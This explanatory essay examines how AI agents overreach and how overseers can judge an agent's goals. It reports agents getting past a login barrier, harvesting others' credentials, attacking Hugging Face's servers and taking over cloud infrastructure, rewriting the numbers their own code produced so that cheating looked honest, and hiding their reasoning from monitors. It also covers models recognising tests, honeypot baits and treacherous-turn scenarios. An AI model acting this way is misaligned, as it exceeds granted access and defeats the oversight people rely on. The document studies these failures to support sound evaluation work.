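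Irregular also mentions two cases outside its simulation. In February 2026, a coding agent ran into a login barrier while trying to stop a web server, and found another way to get full control of the machine without asking anyone. In the other case, a model collected access tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as somebody else's.

### How often agents overreach

Irregular saw offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs", so it was not a fluke, but that phrase is too vague to use as a rate. The most striking rates from other tests, such as how often Gemini interfered with a training job, come from scenarios that researchers built to bring out bad behaviour.

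A rate is even harder to calculate for real incidents. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. These figures suggest the problem is very rare per run, though a single incident can involve hundreds of runs and OpenAI was still looking for more incidents. The company also says a notification does not necessarily mean there was a security incident.

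METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores known incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide this. Twenty-five involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection, but in none did it effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence. This last finding offers limited reassurance, because an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

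Incident reports also miss the most ordinary kind of excess, in which an agent stays within its permissions but reads more than its task needs. Nobody is likely to file a report when an assistant reads a whole mailbox to book one meeting, whereas an agent that breaks into a portal may trigger an alarm or leave a trail that somebody later investigates. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about agents that got around a barrier, but almost nothing about how much agents read when there is none. To measure that, a tester would have to give agents more access than a task needs and count the unnecessary files they open.

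### Why the agents went so far

Nearly every case began with an obstacle. The Medicare agent met a refusal, Irregular's agents met an access barrier and a blocked download, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had mostly been working on exercises with no legitimate solution. According to OpenAI's figures, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 exercises (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also gave the agents different reasoning budgets and found that agents could be more likely to join the board the more they reasoned.

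An obstacle explains why an agent looks further, but not why it looks in places it has no permission to enter, since it could report that it is stuck. Irregular partly blames prompts that discourage agents from reporting this, such as an instruction to analyse any error and "find a way to proceed". Developers write such prompts because they help agents finish more tasks. Each of Irregular's scenarios contained both an obstacle and this kind of prompt, so their effects can't be separated.

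A comparison that OpenAI made after the attack gives better evidence that the instructions matter. OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym, using two set-ups. With the system prompt and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its level under the plainer prompts that researchers use. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and the comparison changed the software as well as the prompt. If a difference of that size holds up, a model that is fairly restrained in one setting can be reckless in another.

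#### Mistakes in the tests

Some of these events would not have happened if people had set up their tests correctly. *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) describes a test that Irregular investigated with Anthropic. In a handful of runs, a naming error directed a model to a real company's systems instead of its simulated target. The model extracted credentials and got into a live database. The error explains most of what happened, because the model was supposed to attack a target and was directed to the wrong one.

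It explains much less of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not intend to give its agents impossible exercises or a shared service where they could leave messages, and without those errors the attack would probably have gone differently. But while the errors gave the agents a motive and an opportunity, they do not explain why many agents attacked Hugging Face even though they recognised that it lay outside their task.

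#### Habits from training

OpenAI's best explanation for that willingness is that training had rewarded it. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test website that had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that it had far more control over the machine than anyone intended, and earned a reward by using that control to change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and also earned a reward.

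When OpenAI reviewed one of the internal research model's training runs, it found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. The first improvised message board also appeared during training. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package store asking whether other agents had it, and others began leaving notes too. OpenAI wiped a later board on July 6, but two days later agents built a new one. The model they ran on had trained while such a board was in use.

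This is the same reinforcement by training that Arbital describes for computing power. It fits the evidence better than the other explanations because it accounts for both the willingness to break rules and why obstacles trigger it. Its main weakness is that it rests on OpenAI's own review of records that outsiders have not examined. OpenAI found the pattern in a model it had deliberately trained to be persistent, so other developers' models may show it less strongly. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving its own agents and Australian government websites.

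#### Goals of the model's own

Agents gathering information for a hidden purpose would probably do it on easy tasks as well as hard ones. These agents did it mostly on unsolved exercises, and their bad behaviour fell sharply under a different set-up. Both findings are evidence against a hidden purpose, but neither rules it out, since a model with such a purpose might also wait for a good excuse.

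Some of the agents pursued more than their own scores. Several risked or gave up their chance of passing so that the others could learn something, and one described its decision to leave a reporting program behind as altruistic. This suggests that they cared about more than their own tasks, but OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents, and a habit of cooperation would produce the same behaviour.

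A more suggestive report concerns computing power instead of information. According to a footnote in the law firm Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment*, Alibaba researchers reported in March 2026 that an experimental agent called ROME had, unprompted, diverted some of its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Allens says the agent had worked out that more computing power would help it do its job, but this is doubtful because mining uses up computing power and produces money. This may be an example of an agent acquiring resources without being asked, but a second-hand summary isn't enough to establish what the agent was trying to achieve.

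### Collecting information for later

Investigators found no agent in these cases quietly gathering information over a long period for an aim it had not yet begun to pursue. The Medicare agent was trying to answer a question about health spending. Irregular's agents used the secrets they found to finish their current tasks. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a problem they already had, and their runs lasted days at most, which left little time for long-term gathering.

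Some of the agents did gather information without a definite use for it. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its exercise. It reasoned that even records of failures might contain something new, and that it could "help broader ecosystem", meaning the other agents. Two thirds of the attackers in the sample showed a general interest in credentials or infrastructure. The convergence thesis predicts roughly this, since a credential can help with many different tasks, but it happened during an attack that already had a purpose.

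On July 19, about a week after most of the attackers had stopped, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in the package store, including a stored key. The later agents, which ran on a different internal model, used the key to regain administrator access to the store and then gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. OpenAI describes the material as left over from the earlier activity, and nothing in its account suggests that the earlier agents had saved it for this purpose.

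## What harmless behaviour during information gathering shows about an agent's goal

Most goals give an agent a reason to read widely, so an administrator who sees her AI office assistant reading learns almost nothing about its goal. A harmless assistant and one with an unintended goal can leave identical access logs. A goal is easier to infer after an agent has done something wrong, but it can still be difficult. OpenAI and the outside investigators could read what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had written about their reasons, and they still disagreed about what the agents were after.

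Bayes' rule gives the amount she should learn. Suppose she starts by putting the chance that the assistant is hostile at 5%, where "hostile" means that it has a final goal it would harm the company to achieve. She tests it, and it passes:

P(hostile | pass) = P(pass | hostile) × P(hostile) / P(pass)

P(pass) is the chance that an assistant of unknown type passes. If hostile and harmless assistants are equally likely to pass, P(pass | hostile) equals P(pass), so the two cancel and the probability that the assistant is hostile is still 5%. This is why watching an assistant read its mailbox doesn't help show whether it is hostile.

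A better test might be to leave a working finance login on the shared drive and see whether the assistant uses it. How much a pass tells the administrator depends on how often a hostile assistant would also pass. For example, if 50 of 1,000 assistants are hostile and the 950 harmless ones never use the login, a 98% pass rate among the hostile assistants means that 49 of them pass. The chance that an assistant that passed is hostile is then 49/999, or 4.9%. If only 10% of the hostile assistants pass, the chance falls to 5/955, or 0.5%. The administrator sees the same result in both cases, and she has no known hostile assistants on which to measure the pass rate.

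Repeating the test helps only if a hostile assistant that has passed might fail a later attempt. If each test gave every hostile assistant a fresh 2% chance of failing, about 13% of them would pass a hundred tests in a row, and a clean record would lower the estimate from 5% to 0.7%. But if 49 of the 50 pass because they recognise planted logins, the same 49 will pass every repeat, and the estimate will stay at 4.9%. Likewise, if the five hostile assistants that pass the stricter test do so because they can spot bait, a thousand more logins will leave the estimate at 0.5%. To catch assistants that recognise the bait, the administrator needs a test that they would fail for some other reason.

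### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), tells a story in which driverless trucks and military drones make fewer mistakes as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in an isolated environment. It behaves better each time the group makes it more intelligent, so they release it, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goal once it is strong enough to get away with it.

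An agent can go from harmless to harmful behaviour without any change in its goal. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, explains that a weak agent may do best by trading with others and appearing friendly, while a strong one can take what it wants and resist being shut down. The researchers in Bostrom's scenario were reassured by improvements in the system's behaviour that they should also expect from a hostile system, since a smarter one is better at working out what its testers want to see.

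Bostrom also describes a version without any initial deception. An AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the only way it can do that is to be helpful. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. An AI office assistant could behave similarly on a small scale. If its goal is high ratings for its meetings, it will book good meetings until it learns, perhaps through ordinary reading, that it can edit the ratings. Until then it has no hidden plan, so even perfect knowledge of its intentions would reveal nothing wrong.

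### How long a hostile agent would wait

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that such a system might hold back for decades, since it would not age and the delay might matter little to it. Meanwhile, it could gather resources, knowledge and influence as people came to depend on it for power grids, finance, healthcare and supply chains. By the time it acted openly, people would have lost most of their ability to resist.

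An agent that can wait may not gain by waiting. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success if it acts today and is certain to succeed if it waits long enough. If each year carries a 20% risk that something ends its chances, it has about an 11% chance of lasting ten years and a 0.1% chance of lasting thirty, so even a ten-year wait is barely worthwhile. At a yearly risk of 1%, it has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years and should wait. Yampolskiy's scenario therefore requires a low yearly risk, and several things could make the risk high.

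While an agent waits, another AI system with a different goal may act first or take the position the agent intended to occupy. This risk is greatest when several developers have systems of similar ability.

Developers now replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by early December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* was referring to its recent GPT-6.2 models. Bostrom anticipated replacement as an objection and answered that an AI that expects its successor to have a similar goal may not mind being replaced, and might even malfunction in a way that gives its engineers false confidence in the next system. But relying on that similarity would be a large gamble for an agent. In one of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. This difference in behaviour need not reflect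 a difference in goals, but it suggests that a model can't rely on its successor to continue what it started.

**Discovery.** Waiting gives the overseers time too. Their methods may improve, and they can apply the new methods to old logs.

**Goals that reward speed.** An agent whose goal is a good meeting next Wednesday gains nothing from being in a strong position in 2050. Many tasks people give agents have similar deadlines, but a goal an agent picked up by accident in training might not.

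Some hostile agents would therefore act early and clumsily, and people would notice. A long clean record is thus more informative than the treacherous turn alone would suggest, if the agent has had real opportunities to misbehave. Yampolskiy's strongest point is about dependence. A company that can't run without its assistant is unlikely to replace it or look hard for reasons to, so the agent's yearly risk of being replaced falls as its position improves. An agent that gets through the early years, when this risk is highest, might then have good reason to wait for decades.

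According to the forum post *The Rational King*, a hidden hostile agent would wait only as long as waiting remained its best option, and would show no visible signs if it hid successfully. If so, an uneventful world is equally likely with or without such an agent, and the lack of incidents shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether one exists.

If training has given a model a disposition to misbehave only in certain circumstances, every run would be harmless until those circumstances arose. The model wouldn't have to remember a plan between runs, so this could happen even with present-day agents, which seem badly placed to wait for an opportunity because a run often lasts only hours or days. The disposition would get through safety tests only if the model could tell a test from a real opportunity.

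### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

Models are now good at recognising tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that a model recognised standard safety tests 98.9–100% of the time when researchers asked whether it was in a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of US models in a few months.

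Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In 41.1% of samples, Astra said in its reasoning that it was being tested, and this rose to 50.6% when it reasoned at maximum length. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites another case, from an Anthropic document, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model for the same reason.

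The rate at which models recognise that they are being tested varies widely with the setting and the method of measurement. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models in a safety test and in similar real coding work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate based on the model's internal activity instead of its words.

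| Model | Setting | Sign of awareness | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests | Stated in reasoning | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | Apollo's tests | Stated in reasoning | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | Stated in reasoning | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | Stated in reasoning | 9.6% | OpenAI |
| Six OpenAI models | Safety test | Stated in reasoning | 57.0–83.7% | Infobae |
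| Same six models | Real coding work | Stated in reasoning | 4.6–23.5% | Infobae |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's tests | Mentioned unprompted / when asked | 11.0% / 12.5% | Donnelly and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI's tests | Mentioned unprompted / when asked | 2.3% / 45.5% | Donnelly and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's behaviour tests | Internal activity | about 29% | *Evaluation Awareness* |

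#### What stated awareness leaves out

Unprompted remarks are a poor measure of how often a model notices that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 made such remarks less often than Opus 4.5, but when asked afterwards, it identified tests almost four times as often. Asking is also flawed, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working.

Researchers have tried to get around this by examining models' internal activity. Heidari and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activity of six models. At its best, the probe separated test questions from ordinary chats better than chance in all six. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the correlation between the probe's score and what a model wrote about a given prompt never exceeded 0.19. The probe may have detected something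 other than awareness, since benchmark questions also differ from chats in style.

To check such methods, a researcher has to know when a model has noticed a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity just before it appeared, using ten linear probes and two other families of methods, but none did so reliably. They consider this an easy case, because their model relied on conspicuous cues such as exam-style questions. For now, nobody has a dependable way to tell whether a model that says nothing about being tested has noticed the test.

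#### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A test can remain valid even if the agent recognises it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising an evaluation, saying so and changing behaviour because of it, and only the last affects the result. If an administrator planted a login as bait, and a hostile assistant recognised the bait but used the login anyway, the test would still work.

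Some experiments find that thoughts about being tested affect a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues report that, in 2025 work, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI added such thoughts to models' reasoning or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled whether the thoughts were present. But Donnelly and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of open-weight models in which similar edits had small effects at most.

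A more recent experiment suggests that the effect may depend on the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. Cheating by the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, the older model was easier to test because its behaviour changed little when it was told about the test.

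Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and all six did worse in the test than in comparable real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs. When it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, and so had a reason to distrust the warning, it succeeded in only 22.8%. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models simply behave better when tested. They seem to aim for what they think the tester wants, and sometimes they guess wrong. OpenAI adds that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

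#### A dispute over planted bait

OpenAI has run a test similar to the administrator's test with the finance login. It gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted a poorly protected internal service nearby, from which they could steal the answer. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that Sol tried to steal the answer in most runs and Astra never did. It objects that the situation was probably easy to recognise as a test, and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its runs.

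OpenAI reports that this reasoning was mostly about whether the exercise was impossible on purpose. If so, the result is stronger evidence than the critic allows, since a model can suspect the exercise without suspecting the bait. But the model often leaves such suspicions unstated, so we can't tell whether it suspected the bait too. That Astra left the bait alone is decent evidence that it is less reckless than Sol, but weak evidence against a careful hostile goal, because an agent with such a goal would have done the same.

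Bad behaviour in a test can also be a misleading sign of an agent's goal. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects. It often suspected a simulation, so it might have held back if it had thought the targets were real. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly said that parts of their surroundings were simulated before they went beyond their task, so an agent's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor excuse for its behaviour.

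### What observation can reveal

An administrator can learn a lot about an agent's goal from a single sign if hostile agents show it much more often than harmless ones. Three possible signs are requests for information far outside the task, concealment, and what the agent writes in its reasoning.

#### Requests far outside the task

Suppose 50 of 1,000 assistants are hostile, and 60% of the hostile assistants but only 2% of the harmless ones would open the salary folder while booking a meeting. Then 30 hostile and 19 harmless assistants open it, so an assistant that opens it has a 61% chance of being hostile. That would justify an immediate investigation. If 40% of harmless assistants open the folder because they read whatever they can reach, 380 harmless assistants open it along with the 30 hostile ones. The chance then falls to about 7%, barely above the 5% for an assistant picked at random.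 The hostile assistants behave the same way in both cases, but over-reading by harmless ones makes opening the folder nearly worthless as a warning sign.

Opening the folder can even be evidence that an assistant is not hostile. If hostile assistants avoid attracting attention and only 10% of them open the folder, an assistant that opens it has a 1.3% chance of being hostile, compared with 7% for one that leaves it alone. Training assistants to read only what they need therefore protects privacy and also makes the remaining cases of over-reading more informative.

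Nobody has good figures for how often harmless agents read more than they should, but the behaviour doesn't seem to become less common automatically as models improve. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and Sol, its monitor flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for serious misbehaviour, but more often for searching for credentials. In one run, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. The user hadn't authorised that, but the messages were relevant to the problem, and an agent with no aim beyond fixing it might well have done the same.

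Even a rare behaviour can reveal little about an agent's goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic judged that these attempts were meant to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of the model's own. That judgment is probably right, since agents usually overreach when something blocks their work. But a patient hostile agent would also make sure its visible actions served the user. A request for information is more suspicious when nothing was blocking the agent and the information couldn't have helped with the task.

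#### Concealment

Concealment should distinguish harmful agents from harmless ones better than excessive reading does, because harmless agents have less reason to hide what they read than to read too much. An assistant that opens a salary folder and mentions it in its summary may be careless, whereas one that opens the folder and then edits the access log has shown that it knows somebody would object.

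Concealment doesn't reveal an agent's final goal. An agent may hide a shortcut because training rewarded work that looked good. peralice found that Fable 5.2 had sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code, which made its cheating look like honest work. This is worrying, but one would expect it from a model whose only goal is a high score. If the administrator discovers concealment, she should also trust earlier clean results less, because an agent that hides one thing is more likely to have been able to hide others from her tests.

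#### Stated reasoning

An assistant's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of its purpose, because two assistants with identical access logs may write different things in their reasoning. In a set of transcripts that AISI selected as likely to show overreach, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and often exceeded them anyway. Without the reasoning, its actions could have passed for a misunderstanding.

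A written plan to misuse the finance login would be strong evidence that an agent is hostile, though a model may also write such things when it takes the situation for a story. The absence of a plan is much weaker evidence of harmlessness, and it is getting weaker because newer models can do more without writing anything down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. In one of its evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write much less, and it occasionally escaped detection that way.

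## Whether to evaluate capability and access or observed behaviour

An administrator who can't determine her AI assistant's goal can still find out what it can do and what it has access to. If it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, she can install it without knowing whether it is hostile. If it could, she needs some other reason to trust it, and the obvious evidence to look at is its behaviour.

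### Capability tests, access reviews and propensity tests

A *capability test* measures the most a system can do. The tester sets a hard task, supplies the tools, lets the model make many attempts and counts the successes. To find out whether the assistant could break into the finance system, the administrator would build a copy of that system and tell the assistant to break in. If the assistant refuses, she still doesn't know whether it could break in, so testers often use a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

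Passing a test is strong evidence that a model has a capability, unless it saw the answer during training. A failure is much less conclusive, because a better prompt or more time might have changed the result. Testers call the work of bringing out everything a model can do *elicitation*. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that it could do significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. A model may also do badly on purpose, which testers call *sandbagging*.

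Capability tests can themselves cause harm. When evaluators tested GPT-4, they had it write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The attack on Hugging Face also began as a capability test.

In an *access review*, a reviewer lists the data, tools and permissions a system has in one deployment and works out what each of them leads to. The reviewer doesn't have to run the model or know its goal. These reviews usually fail because nobody noticed a path. For example, a reviewer who relied on OpenAI's plan to isolate its ExploitGym agents would have missed the package store the agents shared.

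A *propensity test* gives a model an opportunity to misbehave, sometimes with planted bait (a *honeypot*), and counts how often it does. This is the only kind of evaluation that measures what a system tends to do, but the results hold only for settings that resemble the test. For example, testing OpenAI's model only in the Codex set-up could have missed nearly all of its tendency to compromise outside systems. Evaluation awareness also makes these tests less reliable.

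Developers can also spoil a propensity test by training models to pass it. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars ran cleaner during official tests than on the road. A developer that never trains on the test can still cause a weaker version of the problem. If it drops every training method that produces a failing model, the remaining methods may include some that produce models that only look safe.

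### Capability multiplied by intent

Military analysts have long had to weigh what an opponent could do against what it means to do. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces their rule of thumb to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the perceived threat falls to zero if either does. Singer was writing about disarmament, which reduces capability, and proposed handing weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended instead with the fall of the Soviet Union, which removed the intent.

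Capability and intentions both have to be estimated, and an opponent can usually hide its intentions more easily than its capability. A state that talks of peace while preparing for war seems less threatening to its rival but is just as dangerous. In the same way, a hostile assistant that behaves well in tests lowers the administrator's estimate of the threat without reducing the danger.

Shevlane and colleagues, 21 researchers including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, drew a similar distinction between tests for dangerous capabilities and tests of an AI model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm. As a simple heuristic, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". In Singer's terms, the evaluator assumes maximum intent and assesses only capability. A developer could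 still deploy such a model, but would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

Shevlane and colleagues use "extreme harm" to mean something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Emptying one company's bank account would do far less harm, so the administrator of an office assistant that could do it has to set her own, lower threshold.

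Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes hacking, deception and long-range planning. It deliberately omits browsing the internet and understanding text because these are useful for almost everything, but they are also the main abilities an agent uses to gather information. The administrator would learn very little from testing whether a model can read, since any current model can read a mailbox. The danger depends mostly on whose mailbox it is and what else the assistant can reach, and she needs an access review to find that out.

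Singer's formula has no separate term for access, perhaps because states normally control their own weapons. By contrast, other people decide what an AI system can use. Shevlane and colleagues treat access as one of several deployment features a developer can adjust, along with the number of users and the amount of human oversight. Their examples of tools include web browsing, phone calls, code execution and persistent memory. They also ask whether a model can see many users' conversations at once, which would let it make plans across them.

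### A worked access review

Suppose a developer tests an AI office assistant 300 times and it does no harm in any run. If the runs are independent and the chance of harm in each is p, the chance of 300 harmless runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1% and lower when p is higher. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the chance of harm is at most about 1% per run.

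Both companies let the assistant read a mailbox, the staff directory and a shared drive, and send invitations. On both drives there is a spreadsheet with the finance login. A reviewer who looked only at the permissions would rate the two deployments the same, so she checks what the login opens:

- At Company A, the assistant's machine can't connect to the finance system. The worst outcome the reviewer can find is that the assistant attaches confidential files to an invitation and sends it to outsiders, which she estimates would cost $50,000.
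- At Company B, the machine can connect, and whoever logs in can pay out $20 million without a second person's approval.

Multiplying the largest loss by the highest chance of harm that the tests allow gives a ceiling on the average cost of each run:

| Relation between tests and real use | Highest chance of harm | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves the same in both | 1% | $500 | $200,000 |
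| The model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those | 5% | $2,500 | $1 million |
| The model recognises every test | 100% | $50,000 | $20 million |

The true cost may be far lower, or zero, because the 1% reflects the small number of tests rather than the model's behaviour. The developer would need about 120,000 clean runs to lower Company B's ceiling to $500 by testing alone. Company B could reach the same ceiling by changing the finance password and keeping the new one off the drive, which would reduce its largest loss to $50,000.

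Company A shouldn't be satisfied either, because a $500 ceiling is high for booking a meeting, and a 1% chance of harm per run would mean a 63% chance of at least one harmful run in 100.

If the model recognises 80% of the tests, only about 60 of the 300 runs provide evidence about real use, and the ceiling rises to 5%. If it recognises all of them, the runs provide no such evidence, and the reviewer has only her estimate of the largest loss to go on. She can't reliably tell how many tests the model recognised. Even so, she could accept the worst case at Company A, because most companies would survive losing $50,000, but she couldn't accept it at Company B.

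Her own figures may be wrong too. The mailbox at Company A also contains a password-reset link, and if the link still works and leads to something valuable, $50,000 is too low in every row. Capability tests help when causing a loss takes skill. Suppose Company B had kept the login off the drive, but the finance system had a flaw that only an expert hacker could find. Its largest loss would depend on whether the assistant was skilled enough to find the flaw.

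### What current rules require on access

European rules for the most advanced models cover all three kinds of evaluation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits the companies that sign it to assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where "affordances" roughly means access. Its main provisions on access concern tools:

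- When signatories identify sources of risk, they consider "access to tools (including other AI models/systems), computational power" and access to physical systems, including critical infrastructure.
- When they test a model, they match its expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it work as an agent.
- They update their risk report if a change such as "access to additional tools" undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. If they make the change on purpose, they have to finish the new assessment before they release it.

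AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts the Code's attention to propensities and access as one of its advances on existing practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes that providers have to look beyond capabilities.

But the Code gives access less weight when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories define risk levels "in terms of model capabilities", and may add propensities or "other suitable metrics". A company could therefore examine a model's access thoroughly and still define its risk levels by capability alone.

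The Code also covers data and permissions only briefly. Its list of risk sources is open-ended, but it doesn't mention the private files a model can read or the passwords it might find in them. The strictest access rules protect the model from people, applying least privilege to everyone except the model. For example, signatories authorise only the software and staff that need to reach an unreleased model's parameters, and they review these authorisations at least every six months. One provision does restrict the model. It calls for sandboxes, or isolated environments, to reduce the risk that the model copies itself out.

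According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Those companies should consider how customers are likely to build the model into larger systems, but the chapter doesn't cover the customers, so an employer who connects an assistant to the payroll system has no duty under it to review what the assistant can reach. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may also show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission could enforce against them from August 2, 2026.

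The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary as well. One of the risks it lists as distinguishing AI from other software is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. An assistant that reads every message in a mailbox will read messages from strangers, which could contain such instructions. An access review should therefore consider that an attacker may be steering the assistant, even if the assistant itself is harmless.

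OpenAI's own rules, the Preparedness Framework, set thresholds by capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them "without human intervention".
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

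Neither condition mentions what the model can access in a particular deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can do such things "with the right tools and access". The rating therefore assumes access, and limits on access are considered afterwards, as safeguards.

### What capability and access leave undecided

An access review can limit the worst outcome without anyone having to determine the assistant's intentions. If a reviewer has already removed the finance login, a hostile assistant that has been waiting for an opportunity can't use it. Removing the login also protects the company against honest mistakes and prompt injection attacks. An administrator who relied on propensity tests would have to test for each of these risks separately.

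One objection is that nearly every useful system would fail such a review. An assistant that schedules meetings has to be able to send invitations, and it could attach confidential files to them. Employers face the same problem when they give a clerk a company credit card, and they set a spending limit because that is easier than proving the clerk is honest. Similarly, an administrator can use an access review to estimate the possible loss and decide whether to accept or reduce it, without requiring that the assistant be incapable of harm. This is a good answer when the possible loss is $50,000, but it fails for harm on the scale Shevlane and colleagues have in mind, because no company can set aside money to cover tens of thousands of deaths.

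Access also changes after the review, for example when an administrator adds a tool or a colleague saves a new password to the shared drive. Shevlane and colleagues add that a model might later use other models as tools, including some that didn't exist when it was evaluated. Agents can also widen their own access, as they did at Hugging Face, where a review from early July would have been out of date within days. A reviewer can repeat her work whenever somebody changes the permissions, but she won't know to repeat it if the agent makes the change.

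Another weakness is that testers may underestimate what a model can do. The European Code asks signatories to elicit a model's abilities as skilfully as likely misusers would, and to leave a safety margin for abilities that the tests miss. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with what eight developers report doing. It records practices such as setting flexible limits on the amount of text a model can use in hacking tests, and scoring a model over five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These steps are sensible, but nobody can know how large the safety margin should be without knowing what the tests missed.

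This problem can invalidate an access review too. A reviewer who counts the finance system as out of reach because it needs a password is assuming that the assistant can't get around the password. An assistant that can find unknown flaws in software may be able to reach much more than its permissions allow, and the gap grows as models get better at hacking.

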